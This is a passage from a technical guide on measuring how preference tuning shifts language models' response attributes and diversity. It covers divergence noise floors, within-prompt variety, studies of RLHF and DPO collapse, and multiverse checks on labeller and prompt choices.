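| | Mode (two tones) | Tail (three tones) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reference responses | 70% | 30% |
| Noise floor | 0.0018 | 0.0083 |
| Model A, true divergence | 0.020 | 0.001 |
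| Model B, true divergence | 0.00003 | 0.486 |

A tail divergence of 0.005 for model A would be indistinguishable from noise, although the same value in the mode would be nearly three times the noise floor. But the tail contains the only important change in B. Weighted by the tail's 30% share, B's tail divergence of 0.486 accounts for 0.146 of its total of 0.148 nats. The tail therefore needs its own noise floor, and usually more responses than the mode. To check whether B has really lost its humorous tone, adding prompts that invite humour would be more efficient than drawing thousands more responses to general prompts, although the result would apply only to prompts that invite humour.

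## Separating a change in the average from a loss of variety

After tuning, a model can keep the same overall attribute shares and yet give nearly the same kind of response every time to a particular prompt. Suppose two prompts are each about a different proposal, and half of the reference model's responses to each prompt support the proposal while the other half oppose it. After tuning, all responses to the first prompt support its proposal, and all responses to the second oppose its proposal.

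| | Reference | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Support on prompt 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Support on prompt 2 | 50% | 0% |
| Support over both prompts | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that two responses to the same prompt differ in stance | 50% | 0% |
| Chance that responses to the two different prompts differ in stance | 50% | 100% |

When the two prompts are pooled, the shift is zero, and so is any divergence between the tuned and reference distributions. On each prompt separately, the KL divergence of the tuned model from the reference is 1 × log(1/0.5) = 0.693 nats.

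Small differences in reward can produce nearly this result. Suppose the reward model scores support 0.3 higher than opposition on the first prompt and 0.3 lower on the second. With a β of 0.1, the exact solution to the RLHF objective puts support at 95% on the first prompt and 5% on the second, and the pooled share stays at 50%.

A loss of variety in a model's responses to the same prompt isn't always a fault. If one prompt proposes banning leaded petrol and another proposes bringing it back, taking a consistent stance on each is better than picking a side at random.

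### Measuring variety within and across prompts

Within-prompt diversity is how much a model's responses to the same prompt differ, and across-prompt diversity is how much its responses to different prompts differ. In the example, tuning removes all within-prompt diversity and increases across-prompt diversity.

Averaging a divergence over prompts detects the change but requires many responses to each prompt. The noise floor for two categories is about 1/*n* nats, where *n* is now the number of responses per prompt, and adding prompts doesn't lower it. With five responses, the floor is about 0.2 nats. There is also a 6% chance that all five of the reference model's responses take the same stance, which can make the measured KL infinite.

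For a labelled attribute, it is easier to estimate the chance that two responses to the same prompt have different labels. If *n_a* of the *n* responses to a prompt fall in category *a*, the estimate is

$$V=1-\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Averaging *V* over prompts gives an unbiased estimate even with only two responses per prompt. With 500 prompts, the standard error is 2.2 points if the true value is 50%. But a labeller's mistakes can look like variety. With the sensitivity of 0.8 and specificity of 0.9 used earlier, two responses from the tuned model in the example to the same prompt would be labelled differently 25% of the time.

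Researchers also measure variety in the text itself, without choosing an attribute. The following measures are common.

| Measure | What it calculates | Responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | Distinct sequences of one to five words, as a share of all such sequences | Same number for both models, usually 10 to 16 |
| Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) | Distinct sequences divided by the number expected from random draws, which reduces the penalty for long text | As above |
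| Self-BLEU | Overlap in wording between each response and the others (higher means less variety) | As above |
| Embedding distance | One minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of responses | At least 2 |
| NLI diversity | How often a classifier finds that responses contradict rather than imply each other | At least 2 |
| Vendi score | Effective number of different responses | Well above the expected score, usually 16 |

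The Vendi score comes from the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between responses. It is 1 if all the responses are identical and 2 if they form two equal groups with nothing in common. It can't exceed the number of responses, so a sample of five can't show that a model has ten distinct answers. Across-prompt versions of these measures need only one response per prompt, but they require several hundred prompts.

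Lexical and embedding measures of diversity can move in opposite directions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured both on creative-writing prompts for Olmo 3. From the base model to the final reasoning model, the wording became more varied (EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80), while the stories became more similar (embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20).

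### SFT, best-of-n and RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran an early controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT on about 120,000 posts and then with PPO (β = 0.05) against a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons. They also tested best-of-16, which uses the reward model without reinforcement learning by sampling 16 summaries from the SFT model and keeping the one with the highest reward.

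The researchers measured diversity by drawing 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. RLHF greatly reduced within-prompt diversity on the lexical and embedding measures, while across-prompt diversity fell only slightly. NLI diversity hardly changed. The researchers plot these results without listing the values, but they give figures for a parallel experiment with OPT, an older family of models from Meta. The results for the largest OPT model they tested, which has 6.7 billion parameters, were as follows.

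| Measure | SFT | Best-of-64 | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt EAD | 0.79 | Not reported | 0.07 |
| Within-prompt embedding distance | 0.45 | Not reported | 0.06 |
| Across-prompt EAD | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Across-prompt embedding distance | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Sixteen identical summaries would have an EAD of about 1/16, or 0.06, so the RLHF model must have written almost the same summary of a given post every time. Yet its summaries of different posts were as varied as the SFT model's. This is close to the two-prompt example, and sampling one response per prompt would not have revealed the loss of variety. However, RLHF reduced across-prompt embedding distance in the four smaller OPT models. The reduction was largest in the smallest model, where the distance was 0.63, compared with 0.73 for SFT.

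Kirk and colleagues conclude from their best-of-n results that the reward model alone doesn't explain the loss of across-prompt diversity. RLHF also caused a large loss of within-prompt diversity, but they don't report that measure for best-of-n. Selection alone could reduce it too. If the reward model scored every supportive response above every opposing one, best-of-16 sampling from an SFT model that produced both equally often would return an opposing response about once in 65,000 attempts.

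The study's evidence is also specific to short summaries. In early tests on instruction following, the researchers found no meaningful differences in diversity. They attribute this to using diversity measures designed for short text and to the RLHF models' longer responses.

### Five objectives under domain shift

Karouzos and colleagues compared five preference-tuning objectives in their January 2026 study of domain shift, using the same diversity measures and sampling. DPO, KTO and ORPO learn from a fixed dataset. KTO uses responses marked desirable or undesirable instead of pairs, and ORPO combines SFT and preference tuning in one loss with no reference model. PPO and GRPO generate new responses during training, and GRPO scores each response relative to others for the same prompt.

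The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B on Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. In a second task, they trained the models on engineering questions and tested them on cooking questions. They varied how much the models saw of the new domain. In the most extreme condition, called pseudo-labelling, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote responses for the new domain, and for training the researchers labelled these as preferred and the original human-written ones as rejected.

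The paper measures diversity only for summarisation with Llama-3.1-8B. SFT on Reddit data gave the highest embedding distance. DPO lowered it to 0.23 and ORPO to 0.32, while the paper reports PPO and GRPO at about 0.10 above the offline methods. Pseudo-labelling had a much larger effect, reducing embedding distance to 0.06 or 0.07 for all the offline objectives and EAD from about 0.86 to 0.51. The choice of data mattered more than the choice among DPO, KTO and ORPO.

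Pseudo-labelling also gave the highest win rate on news articles when GPT-5-nano compared each summary with a human-written one. For SFT models, the win rate was 83.37% with pseudo-labelled data and 36.07% with Reddit data alone. A developer who looked only at win rates would choose the pseudo-labelled model and might not notice that its summaries barely vary.

The design can't show which stage caused the collapse, because the pseudo-labelled models learned from the 70-billion-parameter model's text during both SFT and preference tuning. The paper also reports two source-domain win rates for pseudo-labelled PPO, 31.87% in the text and 71.87% in the table, so its claim that pseudo-labelled PPO fails in that domain is unreliable.

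### Training data or the objective?

In the later paper, the same three researchers tracked diversity across the published checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. They generated 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and compared each stage with the base model. The table gives the change in within-prompt embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
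|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

Think's SFT data came from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and the researchers attribute the large early loss of variety to this narrow source. That left little for DPO to remove. DPO removed much more from Instruct, whose SFT data had more sources. DPO can therefore appear harmless or damaging depending on the SFT model it starts from.

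Instruct's loss of diversity after SFT needs careful interpretation because that stage started from Think's SFT model, not the base model. Diversity had already fallen to 38% of the base model's, and Instruct's SFT raised it to 62%, so further SFT can evidently restore some variety. Comparing Think with Instruct doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sources, because their datasets also differ in content and only Think's includes reasoning traces. Suppressing Think's reasoning when it generated answers didn't restore the lost variety, so the reasoning format during generation isn't the cause.

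An experiment with a deliberately one-sided dataset also shows that SFT can narrow a model without any preference tuning. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used questions about everyday decisions with two possible actions, such as an individualist and a collectivist one. They trained models to favour one side and tested them on other questions. After SFT on a small fraction of the data, models picked the trained side on nearly every test question. DPO and RLHF had the same effect in the models they were tested on.

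The multiple-choice measure records only which answer is more probable, so a model that gives the trained side 51% on every question gets the same score as one that gives it 100%. The measure therefore doesn't directly show a loss of variety within a prompt. The stronger evidence is that the models also became worse at taking the other side when told to. In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Extra training on this task restored much of the ability and mostly left their default stance unchanged. Adding explicit instructions to the test prompts therefore helps distinguish a narrow default from a lost ability.

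Other researchers blame the objective, but disagree about which part. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse and that the KL penalty merely opposes it. According to *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026), collapse happens even when several solutions earn similar rewards. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) instead claims that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because the best policy never gives zero probability to anything the reference model could produce. The proof is correct, but a nonzero probability can be too small to matter. If the KL penalty's weight β is 0.1, a stance that starts in 50% of responses and earns 1 less reward than the alternative ends up in about one response in 22,000.

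*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* attributes the loss of variety to the direction of the KL divergence. If the exact solution splits evenly between two stances, a model that always produces one of them diverges from that solution by only 0.693 nats, which lowers the RLHF objective by just 0.069 when β is 0.1. Forward KL, the opposite direction, would be infinite because the model never produces the other stance. Training with forward KL should therefore preserve more variety when the network can't represent the exact solution. If it can, both directions have the same optimum, and any collapse comes from the reward gaps and β.

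The experiments don't settle how the KL penalty affects diversity. Kirk and colleagues found that raising β, the penalty's weight, lowered within-prompt diversity, the opposite of what the exact solution predicts, and generally made the summaries worse. RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's diversity with no KL penalty, so removing the penalty doesn't always cause collapse. But RL-Zero learned from automatically checked answers instead of preferences, and it solved only 50–61% of the problems in GSM8K, a school maths test, compared with 93% for Think. Instruct's reinforcement learning stage also had no KL penalty, yet on GSM8K it removed 37% of the base model's diversity.

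Changing the reward can recover some of the lost variety. Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the model an extra reward for choosing less likely tokens that led to unfamiliar text. They drew ten summaries for each of 2,000 Reddit posts. For Gemma-2B, the share of distinct n-grams was 0.40 after SFT, 0.21 after ordinary RLHF and 0.28 with the extra reward. For Gemma-7B, the figures were 0.36, 0.12 and 0.14. The reward model's scores were at least as high as under ordinary RLHF for both models, so they could have earned a high reward while losing less variety. By contrast, Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which forward KL increased diversity but reduced quality.

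Together, the studies suggest that the loss of variety probably has more than one cause. Narrow SFT data can remove most of the variety before preference tuning starts, and preference tuning can then remove much of the rest.

### When the missing responses were bad

Some of the variety in a base model's responses consists of mistakes, irrelevant remarks and broken text, and losing these is an improvement. Comparing the variety of all responses with the variety of only the good ones shows how much of a loss comes from removing these flaws.

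Suppose half of a reference model's responses to a prompt are off-topic and the other half are split evenly between support and opposition. Two tuned models, C and D, give no off-topic responses.

| | Reference | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good responses in support | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Good responses in opposition | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Off-topic | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Chance that two responses differ | 62.5% | 50% | 0% |
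| Chance that two good responses differ | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Both tuned models are less varied than the reference model, but C has lost only its off-topic responses. In D, narrowing among good responses accounts for 50 of the 62.5 points lost, or 80%.

Karouzos and colleagues applied this method to Olmo 3 on six tasks with checkable answers, measuring variety by embedding distance. Among correct responses, 83.4% of the loss of variety remained on IFEval, which tests following precise instructions, and 57–64% remained on maths. On the programming tests, 38% remained on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval. Removing errors therefore explains most of the loss on programming and much less of it on the other tasks.

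These percentages depend on the measure. Think's correct HumanEval programs had similar structures, which a text embedding may not register. The models also differ in how many correct responses they give. On GSM8K, the base model got about 8.5 out of 16 right, and the final models about 15. The Vendi score tends to rise with the number of responses, so comparing all the correct answers probably understates the narrowing. It is better to draw the same number of good responses from each model, on the same prompts.

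Models with equal average accuracy can differ in variety. On algebra problems, RL-Zero and Think with its reasoning suppressed were both right about 49% of the time. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy by 15 points for RL-Zero and by 7 for Think. Karouzos and colleagues link this to RL-Zero's more varied correct answers. But all correct answers to a problem count as the same vote, so the more likely reason is that RL-Zero's mistakes were more scattered. A model that gets the same half of the problems right every time gains nothing from voting.

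Attributes such as tone and stance have no correct answer to check against. One option is to have people or a language model score each response's quality without knowing which model wrote it, then compare diversity among responses with similar scores. The judge shouldn't be the reward model or share its preferences. If it scores responses lower for being informal, the reference model's informal responses will be left out of the comparison, and a loss of informal responses will look like the removal of bad ones.

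It also matters whether you want the good responses to differ from one another or want many different good responses from a few attempts. The Olmo study cites Shypula and colleagues (2025), who found that preference-tuned models retain higher diversity among high-quality outputs. In the example above, two responses from the reference model are a good supportive one and a good opposing one 12.5% of the time, compared with 50% for model C. Model C is less varied overall, but someone who wants to read good responses on both sides would need fewer attempts on average.

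## Checking how far the result depends on the choices

A confidence interval shows how much a measured shift could change with a new sample of responses if the labeller, category list and set of prompts stay the same. To find out how much the shift depends on those choices, you have to repeat the analysis with other reasonable ones.

In their study of online preference learning, Kim and colleagues concluded that two existing training methods changed their models' responses much more than their own new method did. That conclusion depends on several choices that other researchers could reasonably have made differently.

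### A measurement of feature drift

All the methods in the study started from the same SFT version of Mistral 7B. The researchers trained it with DPO on 10,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback to get an initial DPO model. They then ran four rounds of online DPO training, each with 5,000 new prompts and two responses per prompt. Iterative DPO, one of the two existing methods, uses a separate reward model to judge the responses. In SPA, the other existing method, the model judges its own responses using the reward implied by the DPO formula.

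The researchers' own method, Preference Feature Preservation (PFP), is meant to stop the model from drifting towards whatever the judge favours most. GPT-4o first infers which features people favoured in the original comparisons, choosing one from each of five domains.

| Domain | Features |
|---|---|
| Style | Clarity, conciseness, format, vividness, consistency |
| Tone | Formal, authoritative, sophisticated, engaging, familiar |
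| Harmlessness | Sensitivity, safety, accuracy, morality, trustworthiness |
| User's background knowledge | Basic, novice, intermediate, advanced, expert |
| Informativeness | Relevance, practicality, depth, creativity, efficiency |

A classifier then learns to predict these features from the prompt alone. For new prompts, PFP adjusts the classifier's predictions so that each feature appears about as often as it did in the original comparisons. GPT-4o turns the chosen features into a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the user's request. The model then trains on responses written under those instructions.

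To measure drift, the researchers had each model write one response to every prompt in AlpacaEval 2.0. GPT-4o picked the most prominent feature of each response in each domain, and the researchers computed the KL divergence of the initial model's feature distribution from the trained model's. They plot the divergences without listing the values. By the fourth round, the models trained with iterative DPO and SPA had moved well away from the initial distribution, while the one trained with PFP had changed only slightly.

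The paper also reports accuracies of 0.50 to 0.69 for the classifier that predicts features from prompts during training. The divergences are instead based on labels from GPT-4o, and the researchers don't report how accurate those labels were.

The models' responses also differed greatly in length. The win rates here are against GPT-4 and include AlpacaEval's correction for length.

| Model | Average length (characters) | Change from SFT | Win rate |
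|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 901 | | 7.58% |
| Initial DPO, without system prompts | 1,409 | +56% | 9.93% |
| Initial DPO, with system prompts | 1,135 | +26% | 9.27% |
| Iterative DPO | 1,709 | +90% | 13.13% |
| SPA | 2,412 | +168% | 14.23% |
| PFP | 1,187 | +32% | 15.24% |

### The choices behind the result

Forcing GPT-4o to pick one feature per domain can hide part of a real change or create a false one, because when one feature's share rises, the combined share of the others must fall. Suppose every response from both models is perfectly clear, but headings and lists are the most prominent stylistic feature in 36% of the initial model's responses and 60% of the trained model's. If GPT-4o labels the rest as clear, the share for clarity falls from 64% to 40%. Separate yes-or-no labels would show the increase in formatting and no change in clarity. KL divergence also ignores the order of categories.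 The categories for background knowledge run roughly from beginner to expert, so a shift from intermediate to advanced counts as much as an equally common shift from intermediate to basic.

The labelling prompt is also indirect. It described an arbitrary person who had selected the response for certain features, and GPT-4o had to identify which one that person was probably prioritising. GPT-4o's labels could partly reflect what people usually want from such a request, which would make the two models' labels more alike than their responses. There was no second labeller or human check to test whether this happened.

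The reference model changes within the study. The researchers compared the initial DPO models with the SFT model, and the later models with an initial DPO model. PFP started from an initial DPO model trained with system prompts, and iterative DPO from one trained without them. The paper doesn't make clear which of the two was the reference for each method. The choice of reference affects how large the change in length appears. PFP's responses are 5% longer than those of its own initial DPO model but 32% longer than the SFT model's. For iterative DPO, the figures are 21% and 90%. PFP's increase is smaller than iterative DPO's in both comparisons, but it is slight only when measured against the initial DPO model.

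The researchers put the initial model first in the KL divergence, which is sensible for a study of lost variety, but they don't state a smoothing rule for features that a trained model never shows. They also don't report a noise floor. A reader could compare the plotted values with the average floor of 0.005 nats for five categories and AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, but would still not know how much the divergence varies between training runs. The researchers did repeat the win-rate experiment with three random seeds, and the results ranged from 12.58% to 14.23% for SPA and from 14.22% to 15.24% for PFP.

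PFP also has an advantage on this measure, because it uses the same 25 features in training, and GPT-4o extracted the features for both training and testing. A low divergence isn't guaranteed, since PFP is trained to match the features people favoured in the original comparisons, not the features of the initial model's responses. Still, the score is mainly evidence that PFP works as designed. It doesn't show that attributes outside the list stayed stable. The paper doesn't specify whether PFP's model received one of its feature-based system prompts while writing the test responses. If it did, the score would be even less informative.

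There is also some evidence from measures outside the list of 25 features. Length grew least under PFP. On Anthropic-HHH, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, PFP's accuracy rose from 0.47 to 0.73 on harmlessness and from 0.63 to 0.81 on honesty, while the other two methods got worse on both. However, that accuracy is based on which of two existing responses has the higher implicit reward under the model, so it doesn't measure what the model writes.

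Length could also explain part of the drift, since GPT-4o may label SPA's much longer responses as deep, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. Kim and colleagues tested two reduced versions of PFP, one that assigned features at random and one that used the classifier's unadjusted predictions. Responses from these versions averaged 1,211 and 1,226 characters, close to the full method's 1,187, yet the researchers report that only the full method preserved the feature distribution.

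Iterative DPO used a β of 0.01 in its online rounds, while SPA and PFP used 0.1, so some of iterative DPO's drift may come from this training setting. SPA is therefore the fairer comparison with PFP.

The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that PFP changes a model less than SPA does, at least in response length and in the features PFP tries to preserve. The size of the difference is much less certain.

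### Repeating the analysis

Multiverse analysis is a systematic way to make these checks. Steegen and colleagues introduced the term in 2016 for running an analysis on every data set that reasonable processing choices could produce. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes four steps: list the decisions, find legitimate alternatives for each, remove combinations that make no sense, and run the analysis for every remaining combination.

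For the PFP study, you could use:

- three labellers: GPT-4o and two models from other families
- two category lists: the original five features per domain, and the same list with a "none of these" option
- two prompt sets: AlpacaEval 2.0 and a sample of real user requests
- three divergences: KL in each direction and Jensen–Shannon.

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 analyses. Labelling is the main expense, but the three divergences use the same labels and so need no extra labelling. Two sets of 805 prompts and four models (the initial DPO model and the three trained ones) give 6,440 responses. With three labellers and two lists, that makes 38,640 labellings, or 193,200 if each of the five domains needs its own request to the labeller, as in the original study.

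Only the signed differences in shares show the direction of a shift. There are 12 sets of these, one for each combination of labeller, list and prompt set. Suppose you measure how much the share of formal responses changes from a reference model to a tuned model, and get these results in percentage points.

| Prompts and categories | Labeller 1 | Labeller 2 | Labeller 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General prompts, two categories | +18 | +14 | +16 |
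| General prompts, five categories | +15 | +11 | +13 |
| Work emails, two categories | +5 | +1 | +3 |
| Work emails, five categories | +2 | −2 | 0 |

Ten of the 12 shifts are positive. To find out which choice matters most, take the average shift for each option and see how far these averages lie from the overall average of 8 points. For each choice, the sum of squares is

$$S=\sum_o n_o\,(\bar d_o-\bar d)^2,$$

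where *n_o* is the number of analyses that use option *o*, *d̄_o* is their average shift, and *d̄* is the overall average. The average is 14.5 for general prompts and 1.5 for work emails, so the prompt set has a sum of 6 × 6.5² + 6 × 6.5² = 507. The labellers' averages are 10, 6 and 8, which gives 32. The category lists average 9.5 and 6.5, which gives 27. The total is 566, and the prompt set accounts for 90% of it. In real data the three sums usually fall short of the total, because the effect of one choice depends on another.

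In this table, formality rose by 11 to 18 points on general prompts under every labeller and list, but hardly changed on work emails. An average of 8 points would describe neither set of prompts. Perhaps the reference model already wrote most work emails formally, which left little room for an increase.

Varying the labeller can also reveal bias towards a model family. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026), a study of scientific reviews, had a Gemma model and a Qwen model each write reviews and label both sets. Suppose that in such a design Gemma labels 40% of Gemma's texts and 30% of Qwen's as formal, while Qwen labels 34% of Gemma's and 36% of its own as formal. Gemma's texts then appear 10 points more formal than Qwen's under Gemma's labels, but 2 points less formal under Qwen's labels. Each model labels its own family's texts as formal more often than the other model does, so neither gap is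 safe to report without human labels.

### Why a count of analyses can mislead

Rankings need more care than signs. Take the tone example from the discussion of divergences, in which model A became more neutral and model B lost almost all its humorous responses. The question is which of them moved further from the reference model. Suppose the 36 analyses use these options:

- The labellers recognise all, 40% or none of the humorous responses and label the rest friendly.
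- One category list has all five tones, and the other merges friendly, enthusiastic and humorous into "warm".
- One prompt set is general, and the other consists of work emails, on which the reference model never jokes. On these, B behaves exactly like the reference model, while A is again more neutral.
- The measures are total variation, KL for the reference against the tuned model, and Jensen–Shannon.

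Model A is further from its base model in 33 of the 36 analyses. The three exceptions all use general prompts and five tones. With those choices, the model ranked further away is as follows.

| Humorous responses recognised | Total variation | KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | A | B | B |
| 40% | A | B | A |
| None | A | A | A |

Agreement among 33 of 36 analyses doesn't show that the result is robust, because 30 of the 36 can't detect the loss of humour. They use prompts that never produce humour, categories that hide it or a labeller that doesn't recognise it. The six that can detect the loss are evenly split. Adding a fourth labeller that doesn't recognise humour would raise the count to 45 of 48 without providing new evidence.

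Linde and colleagues describe the same danger in general terms. A million nearly identical analyses will agree and make a result look robust, and many poor ones can make a sound result look fragile. They cite Auspurg (2025), who criticized a multiverse with 3.6 billion combinations and considered most of them inferior to the alternatives.

A classification by Del Giudice and Gangestad, which Linde and colleagues recommend, helps decide which alternatives' results to combine. Some alternatives are equivalent, such as two labellers that have proved equally accurate against human labels, and their results can go into one count. Others are known not to be equivalent, because one is worse or because they answer different questions. A labeller that misses all humour measures tone poorly and should be left out. Prompt sets and divergences usually answer different questions, so it is better to report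 their results separately. In the remaining cases, nobody knows whether the alternatives are equivalent. A forced choice and a list with "none of these" might belong here until someone has checked them against human labels.

The 36 analyses also reuse the same responses, so they aren't independent, and you can't treat 33 agreements out of 36 like 33 heads in 36 coin tosses. Each measured shift still needs its own confidence interval.

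It is best to fix the alternatives, and what would count as a changed conclusion, before seeing any results. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) uses multiverse analysis in this way to guard against choosing whichever evaluation criteria make a machine learning system look fair. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) goes further and proposes committing to an analysis before the labelling model is released, so that nobody can have tried several prompts on it and kept the most convenient one.

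Training choices can affect the result as much as measurement choices. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) repeated an earlier comparison of optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's parameters, and found that claims about which was better depended heavily on the learning rate. Kim and colleagues report that each online method took one to two days to train on four graphics cards, so rerunning iterative DPO with a β of 0.1 would be feasible and probably more informative than adding a fourth divergence.

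### How often choices change a conclusion

Linde and colleagues reanalysed three published social science studies, with mixed results. The first had found more news coverage of China in countries that trade more with it. All 144 combinations that the researchers could fit gave an effect in the same direction, although some intervals included zero.

The second was a study of friendships among schoolchildren. Its finding that helpful children have more friends was stable, since only 5 of 324 intervals included zero. The finding that children befriend others who are about as helpful as themselves was unstable, since only 47 of the 324 intervals excluded zero. The most influential choice was how to measure similarity. With the original measure, the absolute difference between two children's scores, 41 of 162 intervals excluded zero, compared with 6 of 162 for the squared difference. Some combinations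 of choices left as few as three usable classrooms instead of the original 12, which widened the intervals, so many of the 277 that included zero may reflect a lack of data rather than a contrary result.

The third study comes closest to measuring attributes. It used a language model to label sentences by German-speaking politicians and found that left-leaning parties more often expressed communion, roughly warmth and concern for others. Across 960 combinations, most estimates had the same direction as the original result, but their size depended considerably on the labelling model. Linde and colleagues left out DeepSeek-V3, which produced the original labels, because they consider hosted models impossible to reproduce.

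Some labellers also failed to return a usable label, in more than half of all cases for one model, and the failures were spread unevenly across parties. Uneven failures could also distort the measured shift in an attribute. If 40% of the tuned model's responses are formal, and the labeller fails on 30% of those but on none of the informal ones, the measured share of formal responses is 0.28/0.88, or about 32%.

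*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) studies the choice of labeller and prompt on a much larger scale. The researchers use "LLM hacking" to mean that these choices lead to a wrong conclusion, intentionally or not. They took 37 labelling tasks from published research and tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another. An attribute shift is the same kind of comparison, with two models' responses as the groups. Eighteen language models labelled the texts, using five to seven prompts for each task. The researchers then checked whether each conclusion matched the one from human labels.

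They average the error rate for differences that were significant in the human labels with the error rate for those that weren't. This average was 31% for GPT-4o, the best labeller, and 50% for the smallest models. Random labels would have given an average of 53%.

These figures overstate how often a good labeller gets the direction wrong. If human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, that counts as an error, even if the two estimates are almost the same. Errors were most common near the significance threshold, where the error rate approached 70%. Reversals, in which both differences were significant but had opposite signs, were much rarer, at 4% of the real differences for GPT-4o and 16% for the worst models.

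GPT-4o estimated the direction of a difference more reliably than its size. When it correctly found a significant difference, its estimate was off by 41% on average. An error of that size would turn a true shift of 20 points into a measured shift of about 12 or 28. Only 2.7% of these estimates were within 10% of the figure from human labels.

Someone who wants a particular answer can distort the result far more by choosing which model and prompt to use. For 68.3% of the real differences, at least one of roughly 100 combinations of model and prompt gave a significant result in the opposite direction, though some of these combinations used very weak models. Choosing among only the seven strongest models could still produce a false difference in 69.7% of cases where the human labels showed none. Reporting every combination tried, instead of just the final one, makes this kind of selection much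 harder.

Baumann and colleagues found that prompt style, meaning whether a prompt included examples or detailed instructions, explained very little of the risk. It accounted for under 1% of the variance that their regression explained, and the regression explained only 15% of the total. But wording can still affect the results. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reworded one labelling prompt in ways intended to preserve its meaning. Replacing words with synonyms made a difference of about 3 points, which was not significant, but rearranging the clauses moved the results by 8 to 28 points relative to the other wordings. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) also found that labels were unstable across equivalent prompts, especially in tasks that require interpretation, and that taking a majority vote over several prompts helped only partly. Using the same prompt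 for both models removes some of the problem, because an error that raises both shares equally cancels out in the shift.

Recent work is more favourable to language models as labellers. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The three researchers independently labelled the same 100 texts per study. All but one older model agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. Disagreements were concentrated on the same texts for people and models, and clearer labelling rules reduced them. A disagreement may therefore come from an ambiguous category rather than a model error.

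Baumann and colleagues found no link between agreement among human labellers and the risk of a wrong conclusion, which seems to conflict with this. However, they had removed texts on which people disagreed, so most of the tasks with a known agreement score had perfect agreement, leaving little variation in which to detect a link. The two studies also measure different things, because high agreement with people doesn't rule out unequal error rates.

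Nakamura and colleagues suggest using disagreement between language models to find unclear texts and to put bounds on later results. A simple version works for attribute shifts. Suppose all three labellers call 15% of the reference model's responses formal and disagree about another 10%, while they all call 32% of the tuned model's responses formal and disagree about another 14%. The formal share is then between 15% and 25% for the reference model and between 32% and 46% for the tuned model, so the shift is at least 32 − 25 = 7 points and at most 46 − 15 = 31. This range assumes that the labellers are right whenever they agree, and it doesn't include sampling error. It is wide because its lower end counts every unclear response against the shift and its upper end counts every one for it. If the range excludes zero, the direction of the shift doesn't depend on how the unclear responses are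 labelled.

### What a report should state

Many studies omit details that others would need to repeat them. *OLAF* (2025), which proposes a framework for labelling with language models in software engineering, notes that published work sometimes leaves out prompt templates, model versions and sampling settings. Baumann and colleagues recommend reporting every model, prompt and setting tested, explaining how the final ones were chosen, and publishing the human and machine labels with the analysis code.

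The next table adapts these recommendations to attribute shifts and compares them with the PFP paper. The researchers have published their code, which may supply some of the missing details.

| What to state | In the PFP paper |
|---|---|
| Exact checkpoints, and which one is the reference | SFT checkpoint named; unclear which initial DPO model is the reference for each method |
| Training settings that differ between the models | Stated, including the different β |
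| Prompts, and how they were selected | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
| Responses per prompt, temperature, length limit and system prompt | One response per prompt; the rest not stated for the drift test |
| Definition of each category, with rules for mixed and unclear cases | Names of the 25 features |
| Labeller's exact version, prompt and failure rate for each model | GPT-4o and its prompts |
| Labeller's accuracy against human labels for each model | Not stated |
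| Number of responses in each category for each model | Shares shown in plots |
| Average response length for each model | Stated |
| Divergence formula, order of the models, units and smoothing | Formula and order stated |
| Noise floor, confidence intervals and number of training runs | Not stated for the divergences |
| All the analyses tried, and which ones were planned in advance | One analysis |

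The counts are the most useful item to report, because readers can use them to compute any divergence in either direction and to try another smoothing constant. The counts are also enough to estimate the noise floor if there is only one response per prompt. If there are several, readers need the labels listed by prompt to run a bootstrap.

Publishing the responses themselves allows more checks, because other researchers can label them using new categories or a different labeller. They can then see whether the shift remains, even if the original labeller was a commercial model that has since been withdrawn.
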